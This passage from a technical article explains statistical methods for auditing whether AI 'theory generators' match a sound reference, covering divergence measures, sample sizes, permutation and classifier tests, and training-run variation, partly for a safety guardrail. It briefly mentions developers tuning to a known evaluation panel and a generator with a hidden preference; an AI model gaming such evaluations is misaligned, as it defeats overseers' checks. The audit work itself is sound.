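In the Hamiltonian version, the acceleration is minus the slope of H in the x direction, which is −x. In the Lagrangian version, it is the slope of L in the x direction, also −x, divided by the curvature of L in the y direction, which is 1. The two versions use different functions and rules but predict the same motion.

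Fu and colleagues classified each network by fitting its S with a multiple of the kinetic energy plus a multiple of the potential energy. They called the theory Hamiltonian if the two multiples had the same sign and Lagrangian if the signs differed. More than 90 percent of the networks trained on only the spring or the pendulum were Hamiltonian. In a run with 1,000 seeds, Fu and colleagues then added gravity, a relativistic spring and two invented systems, one after another. As they added the harder systems, the theories became mostly Lagrangian.

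The format of the data explains much of this shift, which looks like scientists converging on the truth as evidence accumulates. Hamilton's equations require momentum, but the networks received velocity. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that a Hamiltonian could not reach a low error in these coordinates while a Lagrangian could fit perfectly, and they call the shift "not extremely surprising". With suitable coordinates, both formulations describe the same motion.

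Fu and colleagues also tested agreement more directly by training 50 networks on each of four systems separately. The weights varied greatly from seed to seed. In an earlier test on the spring, one network had used 42 significant terms to express a theory that needed only −x. They then reduced each network's 172 terms to the single combination that varied most across the data. This combination correlated strongly between most pairs of networks, apart from a few reversed signs. They concluded that two AI scientists do agree.

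That conclusion is stronger than the measurement supports. An appendix reports that, on these four systems, the combination mainly corresponds to the true acceleration. Every network was trained to predict that acceleration, so the correlation is mostly evidence that the networks make the same predictions. Networks with different theories could still make the same predictions, just as the Hamiltonian and the Lagrangian do.

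Classifying by sign has the opposite weakness, because it can turn a small difference into a categorical one. Fu and colleagues suspect that some of the learned functions lie near the border between the two types, where a slight change in one multiple would change the label. A separate test measured how well the networks' terms could reproduce each theory, on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. For a double pendulum, the Lagrangian scored clearly higher, at 0.97 against 0.73 for the Hamiltonian. For the relativistic spring, the scores were almost equal, at 0.9999 and 0.9995.

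The seed also affected whether a network succeeded at all. One network failed when the pendulum was added, another at gravity and a third at the relativistic spring, although each had succeeded on the earlier systems. At least one failed early and recovered once harder systems constrained it. The share of networks that had been accurate at every stage fell as systems were added. Averaging over seeds here would combine working theories with failed ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on the scientific study of AI training, warns that researchers who average over seeds have implicitly decided to treat seed-specific details as noise.

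Each trained network in MASS encodes one theory and doesn't sample from a posterior, so MASS is not a theory generator in the sense used here. The variety among seeds therefore can't show how much variety the data warrant. One finding does carry over to theory generators: the networks' predictions agree even though their weights differ.

### What matching marginals can hide

Even after investigators have settled what counts as the same theory, two generators can give every statement the same marginal probability and still have no theories in common. Let X be the statement that a compound blocks one enzyme and Y the statement that it blocks another.

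| Illustrative generator | X and Y | X only | Y only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| F | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Both generators give X and Y a marginal probability of 0.5 each, but F cannot return any combination that E returns. If the body can manage without one of the two enzymes but not without both, the probability of harm is 0.5 under E and zero under F.

Comparing pairs of statements exposes this difference, because "X and Y" has probability 0.5 under E and 0 under F. This check only requires recounting the theories already sampled. It also suits the 2026 Scientist AI design by Bengio and colleagues, which lets users join statements with "and" and "not", so they can ask about "X and Y" as they would about any other statement.

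Comparing generators on pairs of statements can also mislead. Suppose one generator always makes an even number of three statements true, another always makes an odd number true, and each generator returns its allowed combinations with equal probability. Under both generators, each statement is true with probability 0.5 and each pair is true together with probability 0.25, yet the two generators never return the same combination of all three.

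Checking every combination of statements soon becomes impractical, because a list of 100 contains 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, two identical generators will appear to differ on about 250 of the pairs. Investigators can demand stronger evidence for each pair, but that takes more samples. They need fewer if they test only the combinations that matter together, such as the steps of one mechanism or the conditions that jointly cause a harm.

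Averaging over questions can hide a difference even when no combinations are involved. If one generator gives compounds 1 and 2 probabilities of 0.40 and 0.10 of being harmful, and another gives them 0.10 and 0.40, both average 0.25. But a guardrail with a limit of 0.25 would block only compound 1 if it used the first generator's probabilities, and only compound 2 if it used the second's.

Published summaries often pool results this way. On the T-cell data, Deleu and colleagues report an average of 11.25 edges per graph for their GFlowNet and 10.96 for a Markov chain sampler. The averages are similar, but the two methods may still find different edges.

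Friedman and Koller compared features one by one and found large differences that an average would have hidden. They ran a Markov chain sampler several times on simulated data from a network of 37 variables. Most Markov features got similar probabilities in every run, but a few got a probability near 1 in one run and near 0 in another. A network of that size has 666 pairs of variables, so if the probabilities for five pairs changed from 0 to 1 between runs and the rest matched, the average difference would be less than 0.01.

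The remedy is to compare the generators question by question and report the largest differences along with the average. But the largest of several hundred noisy differences will look big by chance alone, so before interpreting it, investigators need to know how big it would be if both generators were sound.

### Fixing the statements in advance

Even a question-by-question comparison can miss a fault if the questions are poorly chosen. In the four-theory example, generator C, which never returns T3, differs from the sound generator A by 0.175 on whether the action does harm. But the two differ by only 0.025 (0.90 for A, 0.875 for C) on a statement that holds in every theory except T4. Investigators who tested C on statements like that one might well conclude that it is sound.

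Evaluators should fix a panel of statements before either generator runs, along with the standard of sameness and the combinations to test. If they chose the statements after seeing the output, they could reach almost any verdict, because some statements will show a difference by chance and others will fail to show a real one. The panel should include the statements that decisions will depend on, even if these make up a small part of what the theories cover.

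Once developers know which statements are on a fixed panel, they may adjust training until the generators match on those statements. They might even do this unintentionally, by keeping the versions that did well. Investigators can guard against this by drawing more statements at random from the same subject and keeping them secret until training ends. If the generators match on the panel but differ on the held-out statements, the match on the panel was not representative.

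Held-out statements lose their value once developers have seen them, so each new round needs a fresh set. They also often miss rare faults. If two generators differ on 1 percent of the statements in a subject, a random set of 100 will include none of those statements 37 percent of the time. Reducing that risk to 5 percent takes about 300 statements, even if the samples are large enough to reveal every difference in the set.

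## Separating spread within a generator from difference between generators

In the illustrative example, a theory from the sound generator A and a theory from the faulty generator C differ 67.5 percent of the time. Most of that comes from variety within each generator, and only a small part from the fault in C. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) illustrates a similar problem in ecology with two forests of 50 species each. In one forest, every small plot contains all 50 species, while in the other, each plot contains a single species that differs from plot to plot. Diversity over the whole forest is the same, so telling the forests apart takes one measure of variety within plots and another of differences between plots. Comparing theory generators takes the same two measures, with each generator's output treated as a plot.

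### Splitting the disagreement rate

Suppose one generator returns theory i with probability p_i and another returns it with probability q_i. The chance that a draw from each gives the same theory is the sum of p_i × q_i over all theories. This sum also appears when the squared differences are multiplied out:

sum of (p_i − q_i)² = sum of p_i² + sum of q_i² − 2 × sum of p_i q_i

The sum of p_i² is the chance that two separate draws from the first generator match, and the sum of q_i² is the same for the second. Rearranging, and subtracting the matches from 1, gives

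chance that a draw from each differs = ½ × (chance that two draws from p differ) + ½ × (chance that two draws from q differ) + ½ × sum of (p_i − q_i)²

The first two terms measure spread within the generators. The last term measures the difference between them, and it is zero only if each theory has the same probability under both generators.

| Illustrative pair | Half of spread within first | Half of spread within second | Between-generator term | Disagreement rate |
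|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.700 |
| A and C | 0.350 | 0.297 | 0.028 | 0.675 |
| A and D | 0.350 | 0.3645 | 0.0055 | 0.720 |
| A and a generator that always returns T1 | 0.350 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.600 |

This explains why C disagrees with A less often than the sound generator B does. Losing T3 makes C's output less varied, which lowers the disagreement rate by 0.053, while the difference from A adds only 0.028. The generator that always returns T1 is an extreme case of this effect.

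An auditor can estimate the last term just by counting matches, because the first equation also says that

sum of squared differences = (match rate within p) + (match rate within q) − 2 × (match rate across)

For A and C this is 0.30 + 0.406 − 2 × 0.325, or 0.056, half of which is 0.028. If the auditor collects 1,000 theories from each generator, there are 499,500 pairs within each set and a million pairs across the two. On average, about 149,850 pairs match within A, 202,900 within C and 325,000 across. The auditor needs to be able to tell whether two theories are the same, but doesn't need target scores, Z or a list of possible theories.

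The count must leave out pairs of a sample with itself, since these always match. Schaeffer and colleagues include them in their measure of spread. With 50 responses per model, these self-pairs make up one pair in 50 and lower the measured spread within a model by 2 percent.

### The entropy version

The same split works for *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable a distribution is. The entropy of p, in nats, is the sum of −p_i × ln p_i. Generator A's entropy is 1.280 nats and C's is 0.974, so the average is 1.127. Mixing their outputs in equal shares gives a pooled distribution m, with probabilities 0.45, 0.3375, 0.10 and 0.1125 for T1 to T4. Its entropy is 1.202, which is 0.075 more than the average.

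That excess is the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. To see why it measures difference, note that each m_i is the average of p_i and q_i. The pooled entropy, the sum of −m_i × ln m_i, is therefore half the sum of −p_i × ln m_i plus half the sum of −q_i × ln m_i. Subtracting the average entropy leaves

½ × sum of p_i ln(p_i / m_i) + ½ × sum of q_i ln(q_i / m_i)

Each of these sums is a *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a measure of how poorly one distribution approximates another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match. So the pooled entropy equals the average entropy plus a term that is zero only if the generators' distributions are identical. For A and D that term is 0.008 nats.

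*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose et al., 2026) describes this quantity as the information an output carries about which model produced it. If a coin toss decides whether A or C supplies a theory, the result of the toss carries ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. Seeing the theory gives 0.075 nats of that, or 11 percent. With A and D, it gives about 1 percent. This is why a single theory barely changed the auditor's opinion in the first section.

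Pooling also avoids the infinite values that the Kullback-Leibler divergence can give when used directly. The divergence of C from A is 0.22 nats, but the divergence of A from C is infinite, because A sometimes returns T3 and C never does. The pooled distribution contains every theory that either generator returns, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence between two generators cannot exceed ln 2.

### The largest gap on any statement

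A divergence of 0.075 nats does not tell a user how wrong an answer could be. *Total variation* does. Take all the theories to which the first generator gives more probability than the second, and consider a statement that holds in exactly those theories. No other statement has a larger gap between its two marginals. Since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the first generator's excess on these theories equals its shortfall on the rest, and so the largest gap is

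total variation = ½ × sum of |p_i − q_i|

The largest gap between A and C on any statement is 0.20. It occurs on "T3 is true", to which A assigns 0.20 and C assigns zero. The largest gap between A and D is 0.09, on "T4 is true". The gaps on the harmful action are smaller, at 0.175 for A and C and 0.07 for A and D.

This makes total variation a natural unit for the tolerance. A's probability of harm, 0.30, is 0.05 above the guardrail's limit, so the guardrail must also block the action under any generator whose total variation from A is below 0.05. Total variation also determines how well someone can identify the generator from a single theory. If two generators are equally likely to have produced the theory, someone who knows both distributions can guess correctly with probability ½ + ½ × (total variation), which is 60 percent for A and C and 54.5 percent for A and D.

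Total variation is hard to use in practice. It can't be computed from counts of matching pairs, and it doesn't split a total into spread within generators and difference between them. Estimating it requires each generator's frequency for every theory. In a large space, an auditor can usually only find the largest gap between the generators on a fixed panel of statements, which gives a lower bound on the total variation.

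### Which faults each measure notices

The second half of the table gives three more invented cases that show how the measures differ. The first two cases have only two theories each, so any probability the named theory loses goes to the other. In the last case, the surviving theories share the missing probability equally.

| Illustrative comparison | Half of squared differences | Jensen-Shannon (nats) | Total variation |
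|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.20 |
| A and D | 0.0055 | 0.008 | 0.09 |
| A theory falls from 0.50 to 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| A theory falls from 0.01 to 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0035 | 0.01 |
| 500 of 1,000 equally probable theories are missing | 0.0005 | 0.216 | 0.50 |

Squared differences mostly reflect the common theories. A generator that misses half of a space of 1,000 theories scores only 0.0005, less than D scores for a mild error on T4, because each missing theory had a probability of 0.001. Dividing the sum of squared differences by the sum of the two within-generator match rates helps, giving 0.33 for the generator that misses half, 0.08 for A and C, and 0.02 for A and D.

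The Jensen-Shannon divergence is more sensitive to rare theories. It is about 70 times larger when a theory drops from 0.01 to 0 than when one drops from 0.50 to 0.49, although the other two columns are identical in those cases. But the larger value, 0.0035 nats, is still only half a percent of the maximum, and an auditor could easily dismiss it. If the missing theory is the only one that predicts a disaster, the auditor should compare the generators on the probability of that disaster instead of using a general measure of difference.

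Bengio and colleagues define a standard for this kind of error. For a chosen level r, a Predictor fails on a question if it gives an answer below r/2 when the posterior is above r, or above 1 − r/2 when the posterior is below 1 − r. Such an answer is more confident than the posterior justifies. At r = 0.10, C fails on "T3 is true" because it assigns the statement zero probability when the posterior is 0.20. D does not fail at any level, because it gives every statement at least nine-tenths of its posterior probability. When nobody knows the posterior, investigators can look for statements that one generator puts below r/2 and another above r. If the two generators share a target, at least one of them is wrong about each such statement.

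### Theories that differ by degrees

Counting matches doesn't work when no theory appears twice, as with the 40 doubtful links in the previous section. If two generators return 1,000 theories each, with no repeats within or between the samples, the estimated sum of squared differences is zero, as if the generators were identical. Entropies computed from the same samples are ln 1,000 for each generator and ln 2,000 for the pool. The difference is ln 2, the largest possible, as if the generators had no theories in common. Neither result shows whether the generators actually differ.

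Measuring how much two theories differ, instead of only whether they differ, avoids this problem. Let d be a dissimilarity score that is zero for identical theories. The average d between two random draws from a generator is its *Rao's quadratic entropy*. *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) notes that this generalises a standard index of species diversity, which treats any two species as either the same or different. That index is the chance that two random draws differ, which is the within-generator spread in the first identity.

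Hadjeres and Nielsen (2020), in *Schoenberg-Rao distances*, apply the same subtraction to any suitable d:

difference = (average d across) − ½ × (average d within p) − ½ × (average d within q)

If d is 1 for any two distinct theories, this is again half the sum of squared differences. The general form covers two families of measures that statisticians often use. *Kernel distances*, such as the maximum mean discrepancy, convert a similarity score into a dissimilarity. The *energy distance* takes d to be ordinary distance and doubles the result. Both work when the two generators have no theory in common, and both treat similar theories as a smaller difference than completely dissimilar ones.

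Hadjeres and Nielsen show that the difference between generators is never negative if and only if the dissimilarity score d satisfies a condition. For a finite set of theories, the condition means that the theories can be placed as points in space with d as the squared distance between them. An improvised score, such as a language model's rating of how different two theories seem, may violate this condition, and two generators could then get a negative difference even with unlimited samples.

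A score can also satisfy the condition and still miss a great deal. For causal theories, the obvious score is the number of links or statements on which two theories differ. If each theory is a list of ones and zeros, that number is the squared distance between the lists. Hadjeres and Nielsen show that a squared distance compares only the averages of the two distributions, which for such lists are the marginals. The score therefore adds up the squared differences between marginals and misses any difference between the generators that leaves the marginals unchanged.

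Generators E and F from the previous section illustrate the consequence. E returns two statements that are either both true or both false, and F always returns exactly one of them as true. A theory from E and a theory from F therefore always disagree on one statement. Two theories from E disagree on either zero or two statements, which averages to one, and the same goes for F. The difference is 1 − ½ − ½ = 0, although E and F have no theory in common. Taking the square root of each count before averaging fixes this, because it lowers the average within each generator to 0.707 and keeps the average across generators at 1, for a difference of 0.293.

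Schaeffer and colleagues also use a squared distance in their study of whether language models all write alike. They collected 50 metaphors from each of 15 models on each of 12 topics, and turned every metaphor into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The total spread equals the average spread within models plus the spread between the models' average positions. For metaphors about time, the total is 0.301 and the spread within models is 0.144, so 52 percent of the total lies between models. For travel, the total is 0.351 and the spread within models is 0.224, so 36 percent lies between models. Two models with the same average position would count as identical, however different their metaphors were. The models share no posterior over metaphors, so the spread between them isn't an error.

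Graded measures can make rare, important theories even harder to notice. Suppose a missing theory has 40 links and differs from a common one by a single link, and that link makes a drug toxic. The common theory counts as a close substitute, so the measure barely changes when the rare one is missing.

### What the two parts mean

Many machine-learning researchers already split uncertainty this way, but they interpret the parts in a way that is wrong for theory generators. They usually study an *ensemble*, a set of networks trained separately for the same task, such as identifying what a photograph shows. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out the standard reading. The average entropy of the members' predictions counts as *aleatoric* uncertainty, meaning noise in the world or the data, and the extra entropy of the pooled prediction counts as *epistemic* uncertainty,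 meaning lack of knowledge. On this reading, a blurred photograph is ambiguous if ten networks all give it even odds of showing a cat or a dog, but if five are sure of a cat and five are sure of a dog, the networks haven't learned enough.

Now suppose ten theory generators each give even odds to two theories of a disease. The disease has one cause, and chance plays no part in which theory is true. The odds are even because the data do not yet favour either theory, so the spread within each generator reflects a lack of knowledge. A new experiment could reduce that spread, but more training should not. Bengio and colleagues specify that training their Predictor aims at the posterior for a fixed dataset and should not resolve uncertainty beyond that.

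Generators with the same target should all give the same odds on the data they already have. If five put nearly all their probability on one theory and five put it on the other, the split points to computational error or different targets, and the remedy is more training or a check of the inputs. Under the standard reading, the remedy would again be more data, so someone who followed it might order an expensive experiment to settle a disagreement that longer training would have removed.

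Researchers in *simulation-based inference* already interpret the between part this way. Their simulators generate data from given settings but can't compute how probable the data are, so the researchers train a network to estimate the posterior over the settings. *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks* (Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes that posterior from the "computational uncertainty" of the network that estimates it. When simulations are scarce, many networks fit them equally well but give different posteriors for new data.

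Alvey, Contaldi and Pieroni (2025), in *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles*, turn this into a test. They train several estimators under the same conditions and compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence for every pair, much as users of older samplers compare variation within and between separate runs. As with C and D earlier, a large divergence means at least one estimator is wrong, so Alvey and colleagues treat the largest one as an indication of the minimum size of the error and let the tolerance depend on the application. For instance, if two estimators give bell-shaped posteriors of equal width, a divergence of 0.02 nats means their centres are a fifth of a standard deviation apart. They also warn that the test can miss an error all the estimators share.

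Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, found a similar pattern in image classifiers. They compared eight networks with human labels on 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about 50 people. All eight networks chose the same label for 50.4 percent of the photographs while the people were divided. Theory generators could likewise agree closely while each returns too narrow a range of theories. Small differences between generators therefore don't show whether the spread within each one is as wide as the evidence warrants.

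On the reversed reading, if investigators can find out which generator is wrong, repairing it is better than averaging it with the others. Users of ordinary ensembles usually average the members, and *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) predicts that a larger ensemble will capture more of the uncertainty that comes from training. Delaunoy and colleagues also average over many possible networks, and get well-calibrated posteriors from a few hundred simulations in a cosmology problem. Averaging can keep a theory that only some generators miss. But a pool of A and C returns T3 with probability 0.10, half the correct figure, and puts the probability of harm at 0.21, so the guardrail would allow an action that A alone would block.

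When generators predict future observations, the spread in their predictions mixes uncertainty about the theory with noise in the outcomes. For example, under the theory that a treatment works in 60 percent of patients, the next patient's outcome is uncertain even when that theory is true. Spread among the theories themselves excludes this noise, which is a reason to compare generators on theories or settled facts where possible.

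### The dispute over the entropy split

Researchers still disagree, even for ordinary ensembles, about whether the two parts of the entropy split measure what they are named for. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, found incoherencies in the two measures and questioned whether total uncertainty is a sum of two such parts. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) concludes that the usual quantities can be poor estimates of what people take them to measure, though still useful for choosing which data to collect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that the between part is inconsistent with the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible uncertainty.

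Some of these objections do not apply to theory generators, because they concern what the parts are called rather than how they are calculated. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the objection that the between part is not largest under complete ignorance. This is a flaw in a measure of ignorance but desirable in a measure of difference, since two generators reach the maximum when they have no theories in common, regardless of how much knowledge each has. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the between part assumes random network weights, but comparing a fixed list of generators requires only a random choice among them.

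*An Isotropic Approach* recommends splitting variance one label at a time. For a statement with marginal p, the variance within a generator is p × (1 − p), and the variance between generators is the variance of their marginals. On the harmful action, A and C have marginals of 0.30 and 0.125. The total variance of 0.167 splits into 0.160 within generators and 0.008 between them (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). This split applies the squared-difference identity to one statement, so it has the same weakness with improbable statements.

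An objection by Christensen and colleagues does apply to generators. They show that in a finite ensemble the two parts cannot vary independently when the average entropy is low, and that this constraint can apply up to (ln 2)/N for N members. For two generators the limit is 0.35 nats, well below the 1.13 of A and C. But the average entropy falls below the limit when both generators give a statement a very low probability. Suppose one generator gives a disaster a probability of 0.01 and the other gives it 0. The between part is then only 11 percent of the pooled entropy, and Christensen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no statements no two answers with the same pooled entropy could make it larger. A small between share therefore doesn't show that the generators agree about a rare event, and investigators should compare the two probabilities directly.

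Christensen and colleagues also trained ensembles of image classifiers of increasing size, from 4 million to 41 million parameters. The between part shrank as the networks grew, to about 20 percent of the total for the largest. The within part was often the better guide to whether an image was of an unfamiliar kind, although the between part should have been. They attribute some of this to the constraint, since larger networks give more confident answers, and note that a larger ensemble eases it. They also discuss Andreas Kirsch's suggestion that a large network may behave like many smaller ones averaged together, so that separate copies differ less. If the same happens with theory generators, larger ones could agree more with each other without getting any closer to the posterior.

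## How many samples and training runs a comparison needs

The previous section compared A, C and D using their exact probabilities. A real auditor has only samples, and two samples differ by chance even when the generators are identical. Collecting more theories reduces that noise, but some questions also require more training runs, because separate runs of the same design differ from each other.

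### One statement at a time

If a generator gives a statement marginal probability p, the share of n independent draws in which the statement holds typically differs from p by about one *standard error*, √(p(1 − p)/n). With 100 draws from each generator, A returns T4 in about 10 percent of its draws, plus or minus 3 points, and D returns it in about 19 percent, plus or minus 4. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 4.9 points.

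The expected gap of 9 points is therefore 1.8 standard errors. By the usual convention, an auditor reports a difference when the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because two sound generators exceed that only 5 percent of the time. With 100 draws from each generator, the auditor would miss D's fault more often than not. To catch it 80 percent of the time, the auditor needs this many draws from each:

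n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two marginals. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap. For T4 the formula gives 7.84 × 0.244 / 0.0081, or about 240.

| Illustrative comparison | Marginals | Draws per generator |
|---|---|---|
| The action does harm, A and C | 0.30 and 0.125 | 80 |
| T4 is true, A and D | 0.10 and 0.19 | 240 |
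| The action does harm, A and D | 0.30 and 0.37 | 710 |
| A gap of one point | 0.10 and 0.11 | 14,700 |

Halving a gap roughly quadruples the number of draws needed to detect it. The formula also assumes that the draws are independent. Draws from a GFlowNet are, because it starts each theory from an empty graph. Successive theories from a Markov chain resemble each other, so 1,000 of them may carry only as much information as a much smaller independent sample.

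Detecting rare theories requires a different calculation. A theory with a probability of 1 percent has a 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, chance of never appearing in 300 draws. To be 95 percent sure of seeing a theory at least once, an auditor needs about three divided by its probability in draws. With fewer draws, a theory's absence is weak evidence that the generator can't produce it.

### The noise floor for whole distributions

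An estimated Jensen-Shannon divergence is almost never zero, even for identical generators, because chance always makes the two sets of frequencies differ a little. Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, approximated its average and spread for random sequences. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive its distribution for banks that monitor credit-risk models. With k categories and n draws from each source, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 4n. Such a chi-square distribution has an average of k − 1, so the noise floor is

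average estimated divergence between identical generators ≈ (k − 1) / (4n)

For the four illustrative theories and 100 draws per generator, the measured divergence between two sound generators averages 3/400, or 0.0075 nats. The true divergence between A and D is 0.0083, so an auditor who measured 0.008 would have little evidence that D is at fault.

The noise inflates the estimates, so those for A and D average about 0.016 nats with 100 draws. Estimates for identical generators exceed 0.0195 nats 5 percent of the time, and those for A and D exceed that threshold only about 30 percent of the time. Detecting the difference between A and D 80 percent of the time takes about 330 draws from each. This is more than the 240 needed for T4 alone, because the combined test has to allow for chance differences in all four probabilities. An auditor who knows in advance which statement matters should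 test only that statement.

The floor rises quickly with the number of theories. For 1,000 equally probable theories and 5,000 draws per generator, it is 0.05 nats, six times the divergence between A and D. This case needs 5,000 draws because Karasan and Hekimoğlu advise against relying on the chi-square approximation unless each category has at least five expected draws. *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* (2013) proposes correcting the upward bias by resampling the data. A correction can remove the average excess but not the random variation around it.

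When both distributions are known, the divergence between them also indicates how many draws an auditor needs to identify the source. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, prove that ln(1/e) divided by the divergence in nats is enough draws to keep the error rate below e. For A and D, about 360 draws from the unknown source guarantee at most 5 percent errors, provided the auditor combines the strength of the evidence from every theory.

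Guessing the source of each theory separately and then taking a majority vote is much worse. Richter and colleagues calculate that the number of theories sufficient for this method grows with the square of one over the divergence, but they assume in their proof that a single guess is equally likely to be wrong whichever source is the true one. That assumption fails for A and D, because the best guess about one theory is "D" only if the theory is T4, which D returns 19 percent of the time. A majority vote over many theories would therefore pick A even if every theory came from D.

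### Permutation and classifier tests

A *permutation test* estimates the noise floor without a formula. The auditor pools the theories from both generators, shuffles their source labels, and recalculates the difference. The auditor repeats this a few thousand times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original. If the generators are identical and the draws are independent, the labels carry no information, so the original difference should be typical of the shuffled ones.

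Suppose 100 draws from A contain T4 ten times and 100 draws from D contain it 19 times. About 11 percent of shuffles divide the 29 appearances at least that unevenly, so the difference would not be significant at the 5 percent level. The same procedure works with a kernel distance or an energy distance, so it can also compare generators whose theories never repeat. *Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (2025) describes an alternative for when one generator serves as the reference, which is to draw many pairs of samples from that generator alone and record how much they differ.

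Both procedures need a measure of difference, and a poorly chosen measure can miss the fault. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) instead train a classifier to find the difference. They label each item with its source, train the classifier on some of the items to predict the source, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If the sources are identical, the accuracy should be near 50 percent, with a standard error of 1/(2√n) for n held-out items. In their experiments, the test reliably distinguished papers from different categories of a machine-learning conference with between 138 and 394 held-out papers. It gave a false alarm in 0.2 percent of trials that compared one category with itself.

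A classifier could find the combination of three statements that comparisons of individual marginals and pairs miss. But it needs more samples, because it can't be tested on the theories it was trained on. The best possible accuracy at telling A's theories from D's is 54.5 percent. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, even a classifier that reaches this accuracy needs about 760 held-out theories, 380 from each generator, to detect the difference 80 percent of the time.

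*A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) warns that a low score can also result from putting too little effort into training the classifier. It adds that the score can be surprisingly high for models that seem good. For example, if the theories are in ordinary language, a classifier might recognise a generator by its punctuation. The auditor should therefore check which features the classifier uses before concluding that the scientific content differs.

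### Testing many statements

At the 5 percent level, testing 200 statements gives about ten false alarms. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each statement must pass a threshold of 0.025 percent. This raises the required gap from 1.96 to 3.66 standard errors. T4 then needs about 610 draws instead of 240, a modest increase for 199 extra tests.

That correction is stricter than necessary when statements are related, as they often are within one theory. A permutation test can account for this. The auditor shuffles whole theories between the generators, finds the largest gap on any of the 200 statements, and repeats this many times. The largest gap in the real data counts as a difference only if it exceeds 95 percent of the largest gaps from the shuffles. If the statements are independent, each has probability one half, and each generator returns 1,000 theories,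 the largest gap between two identical generators will exceed 0.065 about half the time.

Generating theories usually takes little compute once training is complete, so an auditor can also use one sample to find suspicious statements and a second, fresh sample to test them. Differences due to chance rarely reappear in the second sample, and the correction then has to cover only the suspicious statements.

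### How the number grows with the space of theories

An auditor may want to test for any difference at all between two distributions over a large set of theories. Chan, Valiant and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, determined how many samples this takes. They distinguish identical distributions from distributions at least ε apart, where ε is the sum of the absolute differences, or twice the total variation. Up to a constant factor, the necessary and sufficient number is the larger of

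k^(2/3) / ε^(4/3) and k^(1/2) / ε²

Comparing two distributions takes far fewer draws than the k/ε² needed to learn each one to the same accuracy. For a million theories and a total variation distance of 0.10, the formulas give about 85,000 draws for the comparison and 25 million for learning each distribution, ignoring constant factors.

The test needs fewer samples because it counts repeats. If a theory appears X times in one generator's sample and Y times in the other's, it adds ((X − Y)² − X − Y)/(X + Y) to the test score. A theory that appears only once in total adds nothing. One that appears twice adds +1 if both copies came from the same generator and −1 if each generator produced one. If the generators have identical distributions, these two outcomes are equally likely and cancel on average. If the distributions differ, both copies come from the same generator more often, which raises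 the average score.

Chan and colleagues guarantee a correct answer only two times in three. Greater reliability takes more samples, but according to *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020), the main term in the number of samples needed for a large space grows only with the cube root of the logarithm of one over the error rate. So reducing the error rate from one in three to one in a thousand less than doubles that term.

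Even so, the earlier example of 40 doubtful links allows a trillion theories, and comparing generators over them would take about 900 million samples. The same work proves that no general test can use fewer in the worst case. For realistic theories, an auditor has to settle for a narrower question, such as whether the generators agree on a fixed panel of statements.

### Variation between training runs

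Sampling more theories from two generators measures the difference between them more precisely. But even unlimited samples can't show whether that difference is larger than the usual variation between training runs, because each generator comes from a single run. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) treats separately trained models as random draws from a distribution created by the randomness of training. On that view, a million theories from A and a million from D still represent only one training run each.

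Suppose investigators train ten reference generators with A's recipe, changing only the random start and the order of the training examples. These generators give T4 an average probability of 0.10, while D gives it 0.19. Whether chance differences in training could explain that gap depends on how much the probability varies across the reference runs.

If the ten runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, D is nine standard deviations from their mean of 0.10. Assuming bell-shaped variation, an eleventh run would have a 95 percent chance of falling between about 0.08 and 0.12, so D almost certainly differs for some reason other than ordinary variation. If the standard deviation is 0.06, that range widens to between zero and 0.24, and nearly one ordinary run in five would be at least as far from 0.10 as D.

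D can still be inaccurate after a result of the second kind. The correct probability is 0.10, so reference runs that vary by 0.06 are often badly wrong too. The likely problem is computational error throughout the recipe, so it would be premature to investigate D for a hidden preference.

The number of draws still matters, because sampling noise also makes runs look different. With 100 draws from each, ten identical generators would show a standard deviation of about 0.03 for T4. Investigators should subtract the sampling variance, p(1 − p)/n, from the observed variance before attributing the rest to training.

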